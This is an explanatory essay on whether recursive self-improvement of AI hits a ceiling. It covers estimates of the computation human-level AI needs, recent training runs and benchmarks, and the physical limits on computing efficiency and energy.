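# Limits on self-improving AI: how much human-level AI could require and where progress could stop

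## What a ceiling on self-improving AI means

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that takes part in the research behind its own successors. AI companies already give their systems some of this work, such as writing code and running experiments. If the resulting systems are better researchers than their predecessors, they can contribute more to the next round of research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers disagree about how much the term covers. *When AI builds itself*, by the leading AI company Anthropic, uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human help. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term much more widely, even to cases where people still do nearly all the work or where the gains soon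 dwindle. The wider sense suits a discussion of limits better because it does not assume success. In that sense, a self-improvement loop exists whenever AI systems contribute to research that produces better AI systems, which contribute more in turn.

Many people expect such a loop to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, and then far more capable systems. They could be wrong if AGI needs vastly more computing power than they suppose, or if the loop reaches a ceiling, a level of capability at which AI stops improving, whatever the cause.

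### Good's argument and the step it skips

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

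This establishes at most one round of improvement. An intelligence explosion needs many, and Ord observes that Good left the repetition implicit, with the first AI building a second, the second building a third, and each being better at AI research than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers later made this step explicit with an argument by induction. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out the argument: if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations will produce a superintelligent AI. This assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next AI, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

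Without that assumption, the conclusion does not follow even if every machine in the series can design a better one, because the improvements can shrink. Suppose the first round adds 1 to capability on some scale and each later round adds half as much as the one before it. The total gain never reaches 2. If the gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink, but their total eventually passes any given level, though it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 10. Each machine can design a better one in both cases, but only the first case has a ceiling.

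Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to itself. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. Such a program applies the same fixed tricks every time, whereas a system that improves as a researcher could find new ones. Yampolskiy treats this as the difference that matters and reserves the word "recursive" for systems that get better at improving themselves, but he leaves open whether even those have an upper bound on their improvements. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that the explosion Good said would "unquestionably" follow may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if the loop has to wait for some scarce input.

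### Three loops and a common unit

Good wrote in general terms of machines designing machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops that can run at once. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and anything else that gets more out of existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC, so that each chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes building the factories and mining the raw materials.

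The loops run at very different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Introducing a new chip technology takes many months, because factories have to adopt it and then print a stock of chips. Building a new factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the data for it themselves. It expects chip production to come last, because that needs advanced robots. These delays limit how fast a loop can progress, but they do not by themselves put a ceiling on how far it can go.

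Researchers compare gains from software with gains from chips using effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In an example from METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, a new model uses twice as much computation as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance. Effective compute has therefore grown fourfold.

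In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computation per dollar has recently grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. The three factors roughly match the three loops, but human researchers and investors' money have driven most of the growth so far.

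An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so five orders of magnitude are a factor of 100,000. Ten years at the recent pace would give a factor of 10 billion. Forethought equates about 13 orders of magnitude with four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's language models. That is a little over three orders of magnitude per jump, if the past relation between computation and capability holds.

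### How much AGI requires and where the loop stops

Arguments about limits often confuse the requirement, which is the resources a given level of capability takes, with the ceiling, which is the level where the self-improvement loop stops. Both can be measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute above today's leading systems. If AGI required five, for example, a loop that stopped at three would fall short of AGI. A loop that stopped at six would pass AGI and stall soon afterwards, short of superintelligence, but would still change the world a great deal. If AGI required ten and the loop could reach twenty, AGI would still arrive, but late.

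Self-improving AI will fall short of AGI only if AGI requires more than the ceiling on self-improvement allows. Evidence that AGI takes an enormous amount of computation is therefore not yet evidence that self-improvement will fail to reach it. A proof that a ceiling exists also gives no reason for comfort or worry about AGI until we know where the ceiling is.

A claim about a ceiling also has to specify what stays fixed. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, AI quickly improves its own software on existing chips, but this slows after about three orders of magnitude of progress. Further progress then comes more slowly, from better and more numerous chips. If AGI required five orders of magnitude, software improvements alone would not reach it, and the other two would have to come from hardware, which would take longer.

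Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence. Unlike a person, a digital system can be copied exactly, run faster, and given a larger working memory, and thousands of copies can share what each has learned. Even if no single copy ever surpassed a person, the collective could. This is a good argument about the ceiling, but it starts from a system that has already reached human level, so it doesn't help estimate how much reaching that level would require.

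### Kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six places where a self-improvement loop could end, though discussions often assume that it ends only at perfect rationality. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose games stacked against it, and could not predict some chaotic systems. The next is the limit of intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a civilisation around one star has only that star's energy, and expansion to others is slow.

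Neither of these can hold AI below human level, because human intelligence already exists within a body's worth of matter and energy. The other four kinds might. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other method could do with the same computation. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge, especially what people cannot put into words or know only from context, so a system could be brilliant in general but unable to learn certain skills. Finally, self-improvement may stall before reaching any of these limits because of a defect in the AI that starts it. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold (the software around a model that lets it act in steps) might make some progress, but Ord thinks a takeoff is very unlikely if the model inside stays the same.

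The limits of silicon and of neural networks apply only to those technologies, which can be replaced. But a self-improving AI can escape these limits by itself only if it becomes good enough to invent the replacement before it reaches them. In *Import AI 455*, written in May, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) judged that AI could not yet come up with radical new ideas such as the transformer, the human-invented design behind today's language models. He thought AI could keep improving itself without such ideas, but more slowly. His judgement is already out of date in mathematics, where Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof on the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It is less clear whether AI can also invent new methods of learning, and Clark warned that mathematics and computer science may be unusually easy for AI.

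A ceiling is also hard to see from below. The simplest equation for growth with a ceiling, which Ord borrows as a model, is the logistic:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here A is capability, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. When A is a hundredth of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, which is too little to notice in noisy data. If A is growing tenfold a year, like effective compute, it reaches a tenth of the ceiling about a year later, and growth has slowed by 10%. A year after that, A has passed half the ceiling and growth has slowed by more than half. Real ceilings need not follow this curve, but a steady trend, even one that has held for a decade, is weak evidence of how much room is left.

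### What orders of magnitude can measure

Nobody has an agreed scale of intelligence to use for A in that equation. As Ord explains, people disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than the skills it already has. Even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, we couldn't tell from it whether the top system was twice or a thousand times as intelligent as the next.

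Chess shows that the same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the measure. Players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, and each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line in Elo, and so exponentially in odds. Some measures can even become infinite without much else changing. The average time a system works before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when the system becomes perfectly reliable, even if it does only a narrow set of tasks.

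In this subject, orders of magnitude refer to resources such as computation, because "a thousand times more intelligent than a person" has no settled meaning.

Effective compute does not fully avoid the difficulty, because someone still has to judge when two models perform equally well. METR found no single benchmark that could do this across very different models, so it fell back on an imagined panel of experts who weigh the models' economic value. Ord points out that present methods might fall short even with unlimited effective compute in fields where nothing can cleanly score the output. The amount of effective compute those methods need for AGI would then be undefined.

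### What the optimists expect

"Optimistic" here describes how fast and how far someone expects the loop to go, not whether they welcome it. Several of the people with the shortest forecasts want AI companies to pause.

Clark put the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, a system able to build its own successor will do AI research with no human involvement. For 2027 he gave 30%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he described a system that would make a better version of itself when told to, without further help. His main reason is that AI research is mostly laborious engineering, with rare insights, and AI already does much of the engineering. This would be Good's first step, though, and a system that builds one better successor may or may not begin a long series of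 them.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The samples were tiny, but the median answer was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. When asked to suppose that AI already beat human researchers at open-ended projects a month long, the superforecasters raised their median to 18% and the experts only to 20.5%. The median forecaster in each group therefore thought a threefold speed-up unlikely even with excellent AI researchers.

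The shortest forecasts have since become shorter. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

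The largest reason for the change was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November below 4%. Forecasts that one report can change this much should have wide margins of error in both directions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who shares the general view, keeps the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below one half and worries that some people are overreacting.

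A broader panel is much more cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May, before the November evidence. The question defined AGI strictly, as a system that is better than nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks of every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, in that case, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

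These dates can be roughly converted into effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, systems at the end of 2028 will have about two orders of magnitude more than those of late 2026. If it grows a thousandfold a year, they will have about six orders of magnitude more. Anyone who expects AGI by then must believe that it requires no more than this increase. At tenfold growth a year, 2050 is about 24 orders of magnitude away, slightly more than the 23 or so that Forethought thinks all three loops could supply with the energy available on Earth. The panel's median therefore makes sense only if growth slows a great deal, AGI requires an enormous amount of computation, or the main obstacles are ones that computation does not remove.

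## How much computation human-level AI might need

The human brain is the one system everyone agrees has human-level intelligence, so most estimates of what AGI requires start there. They count computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer, which is also the usual way to measure a training run. Two influential reports from 2020 estimated how many operations it would take to match a brain and to produce one. AI has since grown enough to test those estimates.

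### From the brain's speed to a childhood

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He relies most on the method that counts signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

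Another method starts with a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up the computation required to estimate what the whole brain would need. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical and nobody is sure what all of the visual cortex does. He also considers a limit based on the brain's power supply, since physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. He only briefly discusses the last method, which is based on how much information moves around the brain.

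Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These are estimates of what would suffice with the right software. The true minimum could be lower, because the most efficient way to do what a brain does may be very different from how a brain does it. The estimates also assume a computer with all the memory and communication speed it needs. Neuroscientists have reached no consensus on any of this, and Carlsmith warns that the experts he found may have favoured low estimates.

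In 2020, about $100,000 bought ten chips that together could do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would have been fast enough to run a human-level AI if one had already been trained. But training a system takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

The closest human equivalent to training an AI is growing up. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses 10²⁴ FLOP as its figure for human lifetime learning. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform that much computation in about a billion seconds, or 32 years.

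### From a childhood to all of evolution

A childhood is a fair comparison only if AI starts with something as good as a newborn's brain. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that brain, and AI researchers might have to repeat part of the process. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation repeating all of it would take in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as AGI, but it is close enough for estimates this rough.

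According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Their total computation since the first neurons evolved comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If neurons are 600 million years old, that is about 5,000 FLOP per second for each animal.

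Brain-based estimates of the computation needed to train human-level AI range from 10²⁴ FLOP, if training starts at birth, to 10⁴¹ FLOP, if it starts with the evolution of the first neurons. Measuring the brain can't settle this difference of 17 orders of magnitude, which is far wider than the four spanned by Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed. The choice of starting point is the clearest reason AGI could need far more computation than optimists expect.

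Cotra found neither extreme convincing. She gave the evolution estimate a weight of 10%, because it is based on a blind search, which engineers should be able to beat. She gave the childhood comparison only 5%. She set its median at about 10²⁸ FLOP, well above the simple product, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A much lower figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, was probably big enough to transform the world.

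Most of Cotra's weight, 65%, went to three estimates based on how neural networks learn. They multiply three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for training depends on three quantities. The first is how much computation the system does per second, which she sets at roughly the brain's speed. The second is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. This might be a second or so for a system that predicts the next word, and years for one that runs a company. The third is the number of training examples, which increases with the size of the network. Cotra tried horizons from one second to a billion seconds, in three bands, which gave estimates from about 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP. She considered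 the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

Another estimate, weighted at 10%, assumes a network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes. The last 10% covers the possibility that all these estimates are far too low. After adding forecasts of prices and spending, Cotra estimated a median date of 2050 for transformative AI and about a 78% chance of it by 2100.

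Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, criticized the biological anchors method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still values the method as a way to set bounds. Treating its results as bounds is more useful now, because training runs have since passed the lowest of them.

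### What training runs have used since

Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice the estimated computation of a human childhood, yet PaLM was far from AGI. The simplest version of the childhood comparison assumes that an AI learns as much from each operation as a child does, which was false for the algorithms of the time.

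Later training runs used much more computation. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in early 2025. Grok-3's successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The highest estimate so far is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 940 childhoods, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That estimate comes from Our World in Data, a statistics publisher that draws on Epoch's database.

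Companies rarely publish these numbers. Epoch calculates many of them from a model's size and data or from the chips and time it took, and sometimes infers them from test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* puts the margin of error at threefold in either direction for the best estimates, tenfold for weaker ones and 31-fold for the most speculative. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so another model may well have used more than Astra. But even a 31-fold error is only 1.5 orders of magnitude out of 17.

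The size of a run is also an unreliable guide to what the model can do. GPT-5 probably used less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why. OpenAI had learned to get more from post-training, the stage after a model's first pass through a huge body of text, and this could save roughly 90% of the computation in that first pass. xAI used more data for Grok 4's first pass than any company had used before, but it was not clearly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

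Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the better algorithms in newer models. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows between threefold and sixfold a year. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 730 at the lower rate and 47,000 at the higher one. With 2020 algorithms, Astra would have needed between 7 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. The table's last column shows how far that is from each of Cotra's estimates.

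| Comparison | Estimate with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Orders of magnitude above GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 10²⁸ | 5% | already passed |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 0.4 to 2.2 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 1.4 to 3.2 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2.8 to 4.6 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 5.4 to 7.2 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 9.4 to 11.2 |

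Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to double only every two or three years, which would have multiplied it by four to eight over the same period. Progress since 2020 has therefore covered much more of her range than she expected.

The conversion is rough because researchers usually measure efficiency by how little computation a new method needs to match an old model's performance, which may overstate how much the method helps to reach a new level. The table also counts only the final training run. In all three companies that Epoch AI compared, final runs used a minority of the computation for research and development. Much of the rest went to experiments, the closest AI equivalent of evolution's search for a good brain. Including experiments would raise the computation figure for Astra, but even a tenfold increase would move it by only one order of magnitude.

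When AI training exceeds the lowest estimates of the computation AGI needs without producing AGI, those estimates are ruled out and the average of the rest goes up. The amount of computation used in past training runs can therefore only raise the estimated requirement, and any evidence for lowering it has to come from what the models can do.

### What models of this size can do

Latent Space reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that AGI was here. If he is right, AGI requires no more than about 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods.

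Some of the evidence supports his view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra also scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. Genewein and colleagues list two engineering feats by AI: converting Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's overall index of capabilities in November, scoring above the pre-Astra trend.

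AI does much worse at ordinary professional work. The AA-Briefcase test gives models office projects that last several weeks, with the facts scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026. Models have improved since both tests. But in November Epoch AI tried six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and its *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee.

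Passing these tests requires more than AGI does, because most people could not do Epoch's research or a freelance animator's job either. But people could learn many such jobs given time, whereas a released model mostly has to rely on its training and whatever notes it can consult. The tests are also easier than real jobs in one respect. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI can take over a whole profession.

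### The case for a high requirement

Someone who thinks AGI still needs many orders of magnitude more computation can point to these results. Models do best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer quickly and a company can train on huge numbers of checked attempts. They do worst on long projects whose quality somebody has to judge. Cotra's horizon length would explain this difference. If a model has to learn good judgement about strategy from examples that each take a year to play out, every example contains about 30 million times as much experience as one that takes a second. On that assumption, the computation required could approach 10³⁷ FLOP, even without relying on an estimate based on evolution.

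People also learn from far less data than AI models do. Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion adjustable values (parameters), used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. By that rule, Llama processed about 16 trillion tokens. Someone who read three or four words a second without ever sleeping would get through three or four billion words by the age of 32, so the model used thousands of times as much text. A new employee can also learn a firm's habits from a few examples and keep learning for years. If AI needs large amounts of extra training to do the same in every new job, the computation used to train it once understates the requirement, because much of that computation will have to be repeated.

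Physical work may be harder still. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight, balance and movement but very little time for algebra, so the skills that people find effortless may have taken the most computation to develop. AGI does not have to include these skills, and Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts. But the chip production loop needs robots.

These failures could all have causes other than a shortage of computation, which weakens this case. A model that cannot learn on the job might need a different design, which could require little computation. The failures are better evidence that present methods are a poor fit for some tasks than that AGI needs 10³⁷ FLOP.

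### The case that present abilities rule out most of the range

Astra's abilities suggest that the evolution figure is too high. If it were right, Astra's training run would have used about ten orders of magnitude less computation than AGI needs. For comparison, a training run ten orders of magnitude smaller than Astra's would use about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundredth of what ResNet-152 needed to learn to label pictures. A system that far from AGI should be much worse than a person at almost everything, but Astra solves mathematics problems that very few people can solve, and the same model also programs, does research and uses office software.

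The range of things one model can now do is hard to reconcile with human-level AI still being ten orders of magnitude away in computation. A high score on any one test is weak evidence. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but this revealed almost nothing about AGI because the computer could only play chess. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs ARC-AGI-3, has warned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

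Present abilities are weaker evidence against the long-horizon estimate. It is unclear whether a model has to train on long tasks to do them, or can learn skills from short tasks and combine them. In an Epoch benchmark, an AI worked for 19 days without human help on one of the largest software tasks. That is 1.6 million seconds, which falls in Cotra's longest band, and the model is unlikely to have trained on many tasks of that length. However, an AI writing software gets constant feedback, because it can run the program and see what breaks. The poor results on office projects suggest that the skill does not yet carry over well to work without such checks.

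The medium- and long-horizon estimates are therefore still possible. They are about three to seven orders of magnitude above Astra, so AI would take three to seven years to reach them if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as it has recently.

The brain gives another reason to doubt the highest figures. Davidson and colleagues guessed in early 2025 that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. The estimate for the real model is about a hundred times lower, or about a thousand times a human lifetime of learning. If Carlsmith is roughly right about the brain's speed, a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so that much is enough for human-level intelligence given a good enough starting design. A requirement near 10⁴¹ FLOP would then be mostly the computation needed to find that design, and self-improving AI would need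 much less if it could search more efficiently than evolution did.

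## How far physics lets computing grow

Computation takes energy, and physics limits both how much energy is available and how much computation each unit of it can provide. Davidson and colleagues used these limits to estimate how far a self-improvement loop could go if nothing else stopped it. They split effective compute into three factors:

effective compute per second = software efficiency × operations per joule × joules per second

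Better software makes each operation more useful, better chips do more operations per joule, and more chips use more joules per second. Because these factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Davidson and colleagues found room for about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from making more chips and powering them with sunlight on Earth, for a total of 23. Capturing the sun's entire output would add another 9. They call their work a rough research note, and they leave out regulation, diminishing returns and other obstacles that could stop progress much sooner.

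### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it destroys information. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a chip, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, and the circuit no longer holds any record of which pair it was. By the laws of thermodynamics, that lost information has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which means heat. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is

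E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Physicists tested the principle experimentally in 2012 and more precisely in 2014, in two papers that *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites.

To convert erasures into FLOP, Davidson and colleagues consider an operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which erases 8 bits. The intermediate steps erase a few more, so they round the total to 10. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimate that chips in early 2025 achieved about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a factor of three million (6.5 orders of magnitude) below the limit.

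Repeating the calculation with a 2026 chip hardly changes the estimate. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips can do 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. Dividing by 10⁸ watts gives 7 × 10¹² operations per joule, which is 6.6 orders of magnitude below the limit. With 4-bit numbers the site can do twice as many operations, but each one erases about half as many bits, so the limit also doubles and the gap stays the same.

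At full speed, such a site would take 16 days to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra. With the same power supply and chips that ran at Landauer's limit, it would take a third of a second.

Chips that erase bits probably cannot get down to the minimum energy physics allows, because at that level random thermal motion would keep flipping the stored bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more energy. If whatever replaces silicon needs the same margin, chips' energy efficiency can improve by about five more orders of magnitude rather than six and a half.

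### How far silicon can go

CMOS chips, the kind of silicon chip used today, have a much lower limit. Ho and colleagues estimated it by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them.

A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. Real chips also need circuitry to control the calculation, so the estimate allows for anything from 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The wires cost

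energy per operation = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage, and chipmakers have not meaningfully reduced it per metre for over a decade. Spacing the wires further apart would reduce it, but would also make the chip larger and slow communication across it. Lower voltages save energy until so much current leaks through switched-off transistors that the savings disappear. The remaining way to save energy is to shorten the wires, which requires smaller transistors.

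Ho and colleagues estimated the limit by drawing values at random from a plausible range for each quantity. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip at the time. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The Rubin site is about 340 times below the central estimate with 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers the gap is about 180-fold if, as they assume, the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. Silicon's energy efficiency can therefore improve by a little over two more orders of magnitude.

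Graphics chips, the type used for AI, have doubled their operations per joule about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take 21 years. It could well take longer, because the industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. By some measures, the long improvement in chips has already stalled, according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*. AI that took over chip research might speed up progress, but it would face the same limit.

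Improving silicon's energy efficiency by two orders of magnitude would still be enough to overtake the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match it, as Carlsmith thinks likely, the brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Rubin site, using 8-bit numbers, is about seven times less efficient than the brain, but silicon at its limit would be more than 20 times more efficient. Silicon would never catch up only if the brain's true figure is near 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. Energy is therefore a weak reason to think that machines must stay below human level.

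Ho and colleagues leave out several technologies that could exceed their limit, including chips that send signals as light, store data where they process it, or use carbon nanotubes as wires. They also leave out reversible computing, the most radical of these options. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* says supercomputers will need it once conventional gains run out.

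### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer destroys information, which a reversible computer avoids. Each of its gates keeps enough information in its output to reconstruct the input. Once the computer has copied out its answer, it runs its steps backwards, which clears the intermediate results without destroying information. It must also recover the electrical energy stored in its transistors, which an ordinary chip turns into heat at every switch. To do this, it moves the charge gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply for the next operation. The more slowly it runs, the less energy each operation wastes, and in principle there is no minimum. A reversible computer also needs extra memory to hold its intermediate results.

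The energy savings so far are small. Researchers have known since the 1960s that such machines were possible in theory, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The article describes Ice River, a test chip from the startup Vaire Computing. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports that Ice River cuts power use by about 30%, which is less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

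*RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for reversible circuits, notes that a reversible gate that erases a bit loses the whole energy of an ordinary switch, about a million times Landauer's minimum. Designers therefore have to make nearly all of the logic reversible to get much benefit.

*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes replacing moving charges with the spins of single electrons. At a design point Loss considers within reach of existing devices, the energy per gate could fall below the Landauer scale, five to seven orders of magnitude less than a comparable silicon gate. But his worked example runs at 4 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator in a warm room uses about 74 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. Reversible computing is a good reason not to treat six orders of magnitude as a hard ceiling, but it is too early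 to count on going beyond that.

### Energy from the Earth and the sun

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. They thought this share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together these increases give a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 5.

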